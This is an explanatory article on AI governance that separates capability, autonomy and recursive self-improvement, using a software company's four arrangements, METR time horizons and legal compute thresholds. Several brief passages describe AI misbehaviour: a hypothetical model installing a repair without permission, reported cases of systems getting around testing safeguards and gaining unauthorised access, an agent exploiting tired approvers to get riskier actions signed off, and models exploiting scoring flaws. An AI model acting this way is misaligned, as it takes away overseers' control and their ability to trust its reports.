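# AI capability, autonomy and the intelligence explosion: three separate questions in AI governance

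## Three separate questions about an AI system

AI governance is the laws, regulations, company policies and international agreements that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of the debate about it concerns a few very capable systems, and people often ask three questions about them at once: how well the system can do things, how much it decides and does without a person, and whether its work helps people build better AI faster.

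The first question is about capability, or how well a system can perform stated tasks under stated conditions, such as the tools and computing power it has. The second is about autonomy, or how far a system decides and acts without a person directing, approving or correcting it. The third is about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. Some researchers think RSI could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which each gain speeds up the next and capability rises far faster than before. The mathematician I. J. Good put forward this idea in 1965.

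The answers affect one another. A company has little reason to let a system repair software unsupervised if the system does it badly. But answering one question does not settle the other two.

### Models, agents and training

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train the model rather than writing its rules themselves. Training software shows the model a very large number of examples and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field with contributions from more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In a second stage, post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding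 good outputs and penalising bad ones. The software that runs both stages is the training code, and changing it can make the finished model better or worse.

A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, from translation to programming. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model can lose this label without changing, because someone has trained a better one.

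A model on its own only produces outputs, so developers build a system around it to make something useful. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several of OpenAI's models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Some systems also have tools, which are programs the model can call to look things up or to act, such as a web browser or a terminal for running code. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act in pursuit of a goal, usually one a user has stated in ordinary language. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that autonomy is part of every definition of an AI agent. However, the field has no standard scale for it.

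Deployment means putting a system into use. Internal deployment means that a developer uses a model inside the company, whether or not the public can use it too. Bengio and colleagues note that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, test and use most advanced models, and least of all about models that companies use only in-house.

### Who makes the rules

Legislatures pass statutes, and the regulators they put in charge of a field fill in the detailed requirements and enforce them. Companies that develop frontier models also write frameworks of rules for themselves, usually in if-then form: if a model reaches a certain threshold, the company will add certain safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. They describe most such efforts as voluntary, but report that a few jurisdictions are starting to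 turn some of them into legal requirements.

Companies that only use AI also make rules for it. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, designed a scheme for the company to decide how much each of its AI agents may do on its own. They describe it in *Separating Capability from Permission*.

The term a rule uses for what it covers can decide whether the rule works. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of advanced AI by the research organisation LawAI, gives three reasons. The definitions in a statute fix both its reach and the powers of the agency that enforces it. Courts in many countries read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts had in mind. And a term that starts out as a fair stand-in for what lawmakers care about can drift away from it. The review cites US export controls in the 1990s,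 when officials set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, while the controls grew less effective. Lawmakers run the same risk if they try to limit unsupervised action by writing a capability score into the statute.

### One model in four arrangements

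Suppose that a software company trains its own AI models and uses one of them in-house, in four different ways.

In the advice arrangement, engineers ask the model questions. For example, an engineer asks why an invoicing program rounds some totals incorrectly. The model reads the code and explains the fault, and the engineer writes the fix.

In the approval arrangement, the model writes and tests the repair, but the repair reaches customers only after an engineer has read and accepted it. People in the field call this a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens.

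In the overnight arrangement, the model searches the company's programs for faults, chooses which ones to fix, and installs the fixes while the engineers are asleep. The engineers find a list of the changes in the morning.

In the successor arrangement, the company has its current model work on the training code for the model that will replace it. The current model proposes changes, and an engineer accepts or rejects each one.

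| Arrangement | Who picks the task | Who writes the change | Who decides whether it takes effect | Does the work go into a new AI model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer | No |
| Approval | Engineer | Model | Engineer | No |
| Overnight | Model | Model | Model | No |
| Successor | Engineer | Model | Engineer | Yes |

The model's capability is the same in all four arrangements, because the company has not retrained it or given it better tools or more computing power. Given the same hundred broken programs under the same conditions, it would fix about the same number in each arrangement. The repairs that reach customers might differ in quality, because an engineer who reads every change will catch some bad ones and perhaps reject some good ones, but that difference reflects the model and the engineer working together. The overnight arrangement uses the model's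 ability to finish a task without help, which the advice arrangement does not, but the model had that ability all along.

Autonomy, however, increases from the advice arrangement to the approval arrangement to the overnight arrangement. Under advice, engineers make every decision in the table. Under approval, they let the system write the change, and under the overnight arrangement they hand over every decision.

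Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, similarly imagine an agent with a fixed model, fixed tools and a fixed computer. They ask it each time to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and vary only the user's role. At a low level of autonomy, the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises what the user is reading. At a higher level, the agent plans and does the research, consulting the user along the way. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy can be a design decision, separate from capability. An agent with limited capability may also have high autonomy, for example if it can use only a calculator but works through calculations all day with nobody watching. Zheng and colleagues point to human organisations, where an employee may be able to do a task alone and still need a manager's approval first.

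Common tests of agents obscure this difference. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored test tasks. A software-repair benchmark would give the company's model the same score in the advice arrangement as in the overnight one, so a regulator could not tell from the score which arrangement the company was using.

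A system's permitted autonomy is what a company or a law authorises it to decide and do without a person, and its exercised autonomy is what it actually decides and does without one. The table shows only what the company permits. A model in the approval arrangement that found a way to install a repair without waiting for the engineer would be exercising more autonomy than it was permitted. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a statement by heads of government and ministers published by the President of the Republic of Finland in 2026, refers to recent cases of this kind, in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

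### Feedback without full autonomy

The successor arrangement adds a loop to the approval arrangement without giving the model any more freedom. The model proposes a change to the training code, an engineer accepts it, and the company uses the new code to train the next model, which then takes over proposing changes. If the new model proposes better changes than the old one did, or proposes them faster, the model after that will improve too. AI has then helped to build better AI, even though an engineer approved every change.

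The loop can also fail to close. For example, the change might make the next model cheaper to run but no better at improving training code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes the general point that a change to one component need not improve a system's overall research ability, and that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself demonstrate sustained improvement. The loop may also close only partly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, sorts them by the kind of improvement and by how far the loop is closed.

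Something close to the successor arrangement already exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase in May 2026. Engineers directed and reviewed much of that work. The figure is not limited to code for training models, so it does not show how much Claude contributed to its successors.

Writers disagree about whether to call this recursive self-improvement. Anthropic uses the term only for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that AI has not reached that point and will not inevitably do so. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies it to any process in which AI helps with its own research and development and the improved AI then helps more. The broad sense is more useful for keeping the questions separate, because it leaves open how much of the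 work people do. Under Anthropic's definition, the company in the example could run its loop for years, with each model better than the last at improving the next, and the process would not count as recursive self-improvement while engineers were still involved.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) does not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts as RSI even cases in which the gains soon fizzle out or only multiply the speed of progress by some amount. A very capable model does not guarantee an explosion either. In the mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvement starts to amplify itself when the whole system of AI research crosses a stability boundary, not when AI reaches a particular level of intelligence. Some definitions of an explosion include autonomy. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating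 AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it as a process that, past a certain point, no longer needs human intervention. The same study found that researchers were divided over whether an explosion is possible.

### Why the difference matters for rules

If lawmakers regulated the company in the example with a rule for models above a certain level of capability, the rule would cover all four arrangements or none, because the model is the same in each. A rule requiring a person to approve every change before it takes effect would forbid the overnight arrangement but allow the successor arrangement. A ban on using AI to build its successor would do the opposite. A rule that applied only when a company released a model to the public would cover none of the four, because all are internal deployments.

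As of late 2026, lawmakers have put these words into bills, and AI companies have put them into the policies that govern their own models. In July the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) urged governments not to permit "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" without the means to monitor and halt it. Later that month more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they could be close to automating AI research, the Arms Control Association reported in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. In September the President of Finland published a statement asking that AI remain under "human direction, oversight and control" and that states explore an international institution to convene them when AI crosses "capability thresholds". In November a group of governments and AI companies pledged to test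 the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026).

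## Capability: what a system can do and how it is measured

Capability means performance on stated tasks under stated conditions, so checking a claim about it requires knowing both. "The model can program" might mean that it corrects one-line errors, or that it builds an accounting system overnight if it has a terminal and plenty of computing power. Capability also includes what a system could do if someone used it well, even if nobody uses it that way.

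### Depth and breadth

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a widely used way to describe capability. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The paper replaces a single threshold for AGI with a grid. One axis is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, or how wide a range of tasks it does that well.

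| Level | Performance | Narrow systems (2023) | General systems (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers, image generators | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
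| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | The protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None |

From level 2 up, a system is compared with people who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is judged against that of fluent, literate adults. A general system is assigned a level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the best chatbots competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, and so placed them at level 1. Those ratings are now out of date, but uneven performance across tasks still makes it hard to rate a general model with a single number.

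The grid has only two columns for generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* grades it more finely, with one level for agents that can work across the majority of human cognitive domains. Both approaches require someone to decide which tasks count. Morris and colleagues left that open, along with the share of tasks a system must pass, and offered no benchmark. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the choice of benchmarks and any later revision remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework. A regulator who adopted the levels as they stand would leave a developer of frontier models in charge of how capability is measured.

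Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of the grid and put it in a second table, with six levels that run from no AI to a fully autonomous agent. They write that higher capability "unlocks" more autonomous ways of using a system, but that designers and users still choose among them. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Read literally, that definition would exclude a model that outperformed people at every job but waited for a person's approval at each step, even though the same model could rank at the top of the Morris grid.

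### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports the model's results on a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. At the same reasoning-effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes back its move. The standard harness carried forward notes that the model had saved. The other preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, so the model could build on its earlier work.

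A system's score also depends on how much computing power it uses at the time of use. In the standard harness, raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased Astra's score from 38.6% to 62.7%. The cost of the whole run fell from about $48,000 to about $26,000, because the model needed fewer moves when it reasoned more.

Such choices can decide which model looks better. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes an earlier dispute over the same benchmark. In the official harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. With two settings from OpenAI's API, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, said that a harness custom-made for the benchmark would be unfair, but that general settings available to every customer were acceptable if testers reported them along with the cost.

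Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, and a user with better tools may later get more from it than the testers did. Scores can also be too high if the model exploits a flaw in the scoring. A law that applied to any model scoring above 75% on ARC-AGI-3 would also have to specify the harness, since Astra scores above or below 75% depending on which harness is used.

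Ordinary users may never get the level of performance that a system shows in tests. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert in principle but perhaps only competent in practice, because most people could not write the prompts needed to produce its best images.

### METR's time horizon

A benchmark percentage means little to someone who has not seen the questions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

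METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work fast. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. When METR has no reliable timings for a task, it estimates the human time.

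METR then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as the human time rises. The curve has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half.

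Suppose METR tests a model on thirty tasks. Ten take people one hour, ten take four hours and ten take sixteen. The model attempts each task six times, which gives sixty runs per group. It succeeds in 48 of the one-hour runs (80%), 30 of the four-hour runs (50%) and 12 of the sixteen-hour runs (20%). A curve with its midpoint, h, at four hours and its steepness, b, at 1 passes through all three points. The model's 50% time horizon is four hours, and its 80% time horizon is one hour. If a successor doubles the 50% horizon to eight hours and the steepness stays the same, it will succeed in two thirds of the four-hour runs instead of half.

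A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks near its horizon can still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

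The latest horizon is about one human working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes that figure from The Information's report on METR's November 2026 update and names GPT-6 Astra among the models that reach it. The horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

These values are far less precise than the early ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR had been running out of hard tasks for some time. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra adds that human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview,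 METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, just 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite took people that long. The November update added much longer tasks, but their human times are estimates too.

A model with a forty-hour time horizon has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a person forty hours. It may need only a fraction of that time, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. People often misread the horizon as the length of time an AI can work unattended, which METR says it is not. METR also counts a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a developer cannot lengthen a model's horizon by giving it such a series.

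The time horizon also does not measure what people allow a model to do. In METR's tests, nobody has to approve the agent's steps, so the horizon measures one part of capability, the capacity to finish tasks without help. The software company from the earlier example could use a model with a one-week horizon and still have an engineer write every fix. Measuring how long people leave agents running in practice requires separate data.

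### How well the horizon predicts real work

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. The worked example supports the first objection, since an employer who needed 80% reliability could rely on the model only for tasks a quarter as long. METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short. This reply defends the trend, but it doesn't reassure someone who needs a reliable model now.

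The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR acknowledges: a computer scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight and mistakes are seldom penalised. Witkin also criticises the human times for coming from a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

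The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the middle of each band gives a 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, of roughly fifty minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon grew fast but remained far short of a working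 week. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Benchmark-based estimates for the same success rate are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR's contractors start each task without prior context, like a new hire, while a company's own researchers know the code and might finish the same job in as little as a tenth of the time. But even a tenfold correction would leave the benchmark estimates three or four times as long. Naam also finds that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than forecasters expected. So the time horizon is good evidence that models have improved quickly at well-specified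 software work, but poor evidence of how much of a particular job they can take over.

### Capability in law

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Since that is hard to establish for a new model, the act presumes it for any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion basic calculations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below that threshold. One criterion for designation is how the model performs in evaluations of its capabilities, including its "level of autonomy". The act thus treats autonomy as a property of the model, although it depends largely on how people set the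 model up.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. California's law counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Both laws use the figure to define a frontier model, without separately testing what the model can do, and both reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A compute threshold has two advantages. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, so a law can apply before anyone has a dangerous model to test. Unlike Astra's score, the figure also does not change with the harness. But it measures only the computation used in training, and lawmakers care about what the model can do.

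The link between training compute and capability weakens over time because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing power. If better methods cut the compute needed to train a model of a given capability by a factor of twenty, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take 5 × 10^24. It would then fall below both the Californian and European thresholds while being just as capable.

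The EU defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve, but the threshold for presuming that a model has them stays at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute until officials change it. As developers use more computing power, the presumption will cover more models that are far from the most advanced. LawAI calls this kind of drift between a legal term and its purpose "governance misspecification" and gives the US computer-export threshold of the 1990s as one example.

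None of the three laws' figures includes the computing power a system uses when it runs. Astra's scores at medium and maximum effort differed by 24 percentage points, although its training was the same. A company can therefore make a system more capable after training without adding to the total that the law counts. Compute thresholds work best as a first filter for identifying models that need proper testing. On their own, they are a weak basis for deciding that a model is safe.

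### High stakes with little autonomy

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Morris and colleagues rate it as superhuman because it does this better than the world's top scientists. It returns a structure but sends no messages and runs no experiments, so a person decides everything that happens next. Morris and colleagues nevertheless use protein folding as an example of the second-highest level on their autonomy scale, where the AI drives the interaction and a person gives guidance. That scale describes who leads the work, which is different from who acts.

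A similar, hypothetical program would predict how poisonous a chemical is to people more accurately than any laboratory. A drug company could use it to discard dangerous compounds early, and a poisoner could use the same predictions to select them. The stakes come entirely from the accuracy of the predictions, and reducing the program's autonomy would not help because it has almost none. The compute thresholds would not cover it either, since the European and Californian definitions include only models built for a wide range of tasks.

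A general model can be dangerous in the same way if it answers questions from someone who means harm. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra was the first model to cross OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. By OpenAI's account, it can find unknown flaws in well-defended software and build working attacks on them largely by itself. But an attacker could use it without letting it act by itself, by asking it for a flaw, then asking for the attack code and running that code by hand.

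The human in the loop at every step of that attack would be the attacker, so requiring a person to approve each action would not prevent it. OpenAI instead limited Astra's most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users, which restricts who can use a capability rather than how much the model does on its own.

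## Autonomy: how much a system decides and does without a person

How much a system does on its own depends on which parts of a job people keep for themselves. Most jobs follow a decision-and-action loop with five repeating stages: observing the situation, interpreting it, choosing a response, acting and checking the result. A person can hand one stage to the system and keep another.

### The stages of the loop

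Fixing the rounding fault in the invoicing program involves all five stages. Three items at 33.6 pence each should cost £1.01, but the customer's bill comes to £1.02. Observing means reading the complaint, the bill and the code. Interpreting means working out that the program rounds each item up to 34 pence before adding, when it should add first. Choosing means deciding to change the code rather than, say, refund the penny. Acting means installing the new code, and checking means running last month's bills again to see whether the totals are right.

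In the advice arrangement, the model helps only with interpreting. In the approval arrangement, the engineer still chooses whether to install the repair. In the overnight arrangement, the engineers only check late in the process.

Researchers were dividing work between people and computers in this way long before language models. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied underwater vehicles that an operator controls from a distance. They wrote much about supervisory control, in which a computer does part of the work while a person plans, monitors and takes over when necessary. For example, an operator might set a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut and step in if the nut stuck.

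Their report is best known for a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1, the person does the whole job. At level 5, the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it carries out the action unless the person stops it in time, and at level 7, it acts without waiting and reports afterwards. At level 10, the computer decides everything, including whether to tell anyone.

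A single scale of this kind doesn't show which stage the computer has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, automates almost all of the analysis but none of the action. A thermostat does almost no analysis, yet it turns the heating on and off without a person's involvement. The four functions match the first four stages of the loop. Checking should be a separate stage because people often keep doing it themselves after automating the others.

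Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An engineer who used to write repairs now reads them, which is a different skill. The engineer's choice also depends on stages the model has already completed. If the model wrongly traces the fault to the tax calculation and the engineer reads only its summary, the engineer will choose among repairs to the wrong part of the program.

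### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop if the system must wait for that person's approval before it acts. A person is on the loop if the system acts without waiting, while the person watches and can step in. A person is out of the loop if the system acts and nobody can stop it in time.

These terms describe a person's relation to one kind of action, so an engineer can be in the loop for installing repairs while being on the loop for running tests and out of the loop for reading code.

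Being on the loop also takes time. Suppose the company has an engineer watch the overnight arrangement. The model installs a repair every three minutes, and the engineer needs ten minutes to understand one. Over eight hours the model installs 160 repairs and the engineer can study 48. The company's policy puts the engineer on the loop, but the engineer is out of the loop for the other 112 repairs. The company could slow the model down, hold each repair in a queue, or have the engineer study only the riskiest ones. It could also rely on undoing bad repairs later, which works for code but not for a thousand wrong bills already sent.

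### Three things called autonomy

People use the word "autonomy" for a system's permitted autonomy, its exercised autonomy, and its ability to finish tasks without help. That ability is part of the system's capability.

What a system can do, what it is allowed to do alone and what it actually does alone each need different evidence. Suppose a company's model can repair 80 out of 100 faulty programs when tested without human help. The company lets it install repairs by itself in only 30 of them, all internal tools. At the end of the month, the logs show that it installed repairs by itself in 26 programs, including the customer billing program, where it had no permission. The 80 comes from a test, the 30 from the company's policy and access settings, and the 26 and the breach only from the logs.

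The figures also change for different reasons. Retraining the model might raise the 80 to 90 and leave the other two unchanged. A manager could change the 30 in an afternoon. The 26 can change without anyone deciding to change it. If engineers in the approval arrangement get tired and start accepting repairs unread, the model is in effect making the decision, so its exercised autonomy rises while the policy stays the same. Feng and colleagues call this rubber stamping, and warn that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit it by gradually getting a distracted user to approve riskier actions.

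Published definitions differ on whether autonomy means what a system is permitted to do without a person or what it is able to do. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement", which is close to permitted autonomy. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define it as the capacity to act without external direction or control. *Defining AI Agents* also describes it as a capacity to operate without external guidance. Two regulators could therefore apply different definitions correctly to the same model in the advice arrangement, where it only answers questions, and one could report high autonomy while the other reports low autonomy.

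Companies that sell agents define them differently. *Defining AI Agents* quotes OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which focuses on the result. Anthropic's definition focuses on method, requiring that the model direct its own process and use of tools. Users are also often unsure what an agent will do without them. The same survey describes a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Some hesitated to send a prompt at all because they could not tell how far the agent would go.

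### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy on five levels according to the user's role. Their example is a research task, but the levels also apply to the invoicing program.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Repairing the invoicing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and drives the work, calling on the agent for help | The engineer writes the repair, and the agent explains code and suggests lines |
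| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The engineer rewrites the rounding while the agent writes the tests |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences, but cannot take over directly | The agent asks how the company wants totals rounded, then writes the repair |
| 4 | Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off on important actions | The agent chooses a rounding method, writes the repair and asks to install it |
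| 5 | Observer | Can read the logs and switch the agent off | The agent finds, repairs and installs, and the engineer reads about it |

Consultants and approvers both answer questions from the agent, but a consultant helps shape the work while it is still in progress, whereas an approver accepts or rejects a finished proposal. An engineer acting as a consultant (level 3) might mention that the company's contracts require a particular rounding method. When the engineer is an approver (level 4), the agent has already picked a method, and the engineer has to notice if it is wrong.

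The approval arrangement fits level 4, the second-highest, even though no repair reaches customers without an engineer's consent. The levels reflect how much the user takes part in the whole job, and here the engineer only signs off at the end. Feng and colleagues note that an agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. A law that required only "a human in the loop" would accept either design, so lawmakers who want close supervision have to state how often and at which stages the person decides.

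At level 5 the user can't give the agent any instructions once it has started. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors build up over many steps with nobody to catch them. They make exceptions for work so complex that people would add more mistakes than they removed, and for work in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions can't affect anything outside.

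Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot then becomes the user of a specialised medical agent. Suppose the software company used one agent to request and approve repairs and a second agent to write them. The second agent would still be at level 4, because it has an approver, even though no person had approved anything. The definition suits a designer working out how agents should cooperate, but a regulator who wants people to stay in charge would have to count only human users.

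### Tools as a separate control

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely, for whatever prompts an action, so the term applies whether or not machines have minds. In practice, agency depends heavily on an agent's tools. The calculator agent that works all day unsupervised has high autonomy but low agency, because it can do only one kind of thing. An agent that has a browser, a terminal and a company credit card but keeps stopping to ask its user for guidance has more agency and less autonomy.

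They distinguish autonomy from agency because people can control an agent by limiting either one. The software company could limit autonomy by telling its model to ask before installing repairs, or limit agency by withholding the password that installing requires. Both keep the model from installing repairs on its own as long as it follows instructions. If it ignores or misreads them, only the missing password stops it. But withholding the password also rules out the overnight arrangement for every program, whereas the company could tell the model to ask only for some programs.

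### Autonomy beside efficacy, goals and generality

Autonomy is one of four dimensions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use to describe an agent. They adapt their six autonomy levels from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars. At A.0 the system can act only as its principal, the person or group directing it, dictates. At A.1 it carries out a single automated task, and at A.2 it carries out several while the principal stays ready to take over. At A.3 it does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything independently in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in all others. At A.5 it needs no oversight in any circumstances.

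Efficacy is an agent's ability to perceive its environment and have an effect on it. It depends on how much the agent can change and on how much the environment matters. The effect may be minor, intermediate or comprehensive. The environment may be simulated, mediated (the agent affects the real world only through people) or physical. If we number each of these from 1 to 3 in that order, the efficacy level in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix is a simple sum:

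E = effect + environment − 1

An agent with minor effects in a simulation scores E.1, and one with comprehensive control of a physical environment scores E.5. An agent that can only observe scores E.0 in any environment. Because the score is a sum, some very different agents get the same one. For example, a robot that can make small changes to a real factory and a program with complete control of a simulated factory both score E.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the levels as rough guides and accept that the weights may need adjusting.

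The matrix also has no obvious place for an agent that acts directly on live software. When the model in the overnight arrangement changes the billing program, customers receive different bills the next day. No person stands between the model and the effect, so the environment is not mediated, but the model has not touched a physical object either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's example of a financial agent that makes trades worth millions of dollars is hard to place for the same reason. Because so many AI agents work through software, a regulator would need to add a category for them.

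Goal complexity ranges from turning off a light switch to setting a country's interest rate. At higher levels, an agent breaks a goal into parts and balances them against one another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest the time people need for a task as one proxy for its complexity, and METR's time horizon is also based on this measure. Goal complexity and generality, the last dimension, are both aspects of capability, while efficacy combines capability with the tools and environment that people give the agent.

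Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems on all four dimensions.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy rating, A.3. AlphaGo chooses its own moves but can affect only a game of Go, while Claude with tools can operate a computer. A rule that applied to every system rated A.3 would cover both. Waymo's car has the highest autonomy rating of the four systems but is less general than ChatGPT-3.5, which can translate, advise and write code, though it cannot act online. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments of four older systems, so they are weak evidence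 about how the dimensions relate in general, but they do show that a system can rank high on one dimension and low on another.

A profile applies to a particular deployment and can change without retraining. Giving a model a browser or a memory changes what it can affect and how long a plan it can follow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore see a case for regularly reassessing agents in the setting where people use them.

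### Whether autonomy comes in levels

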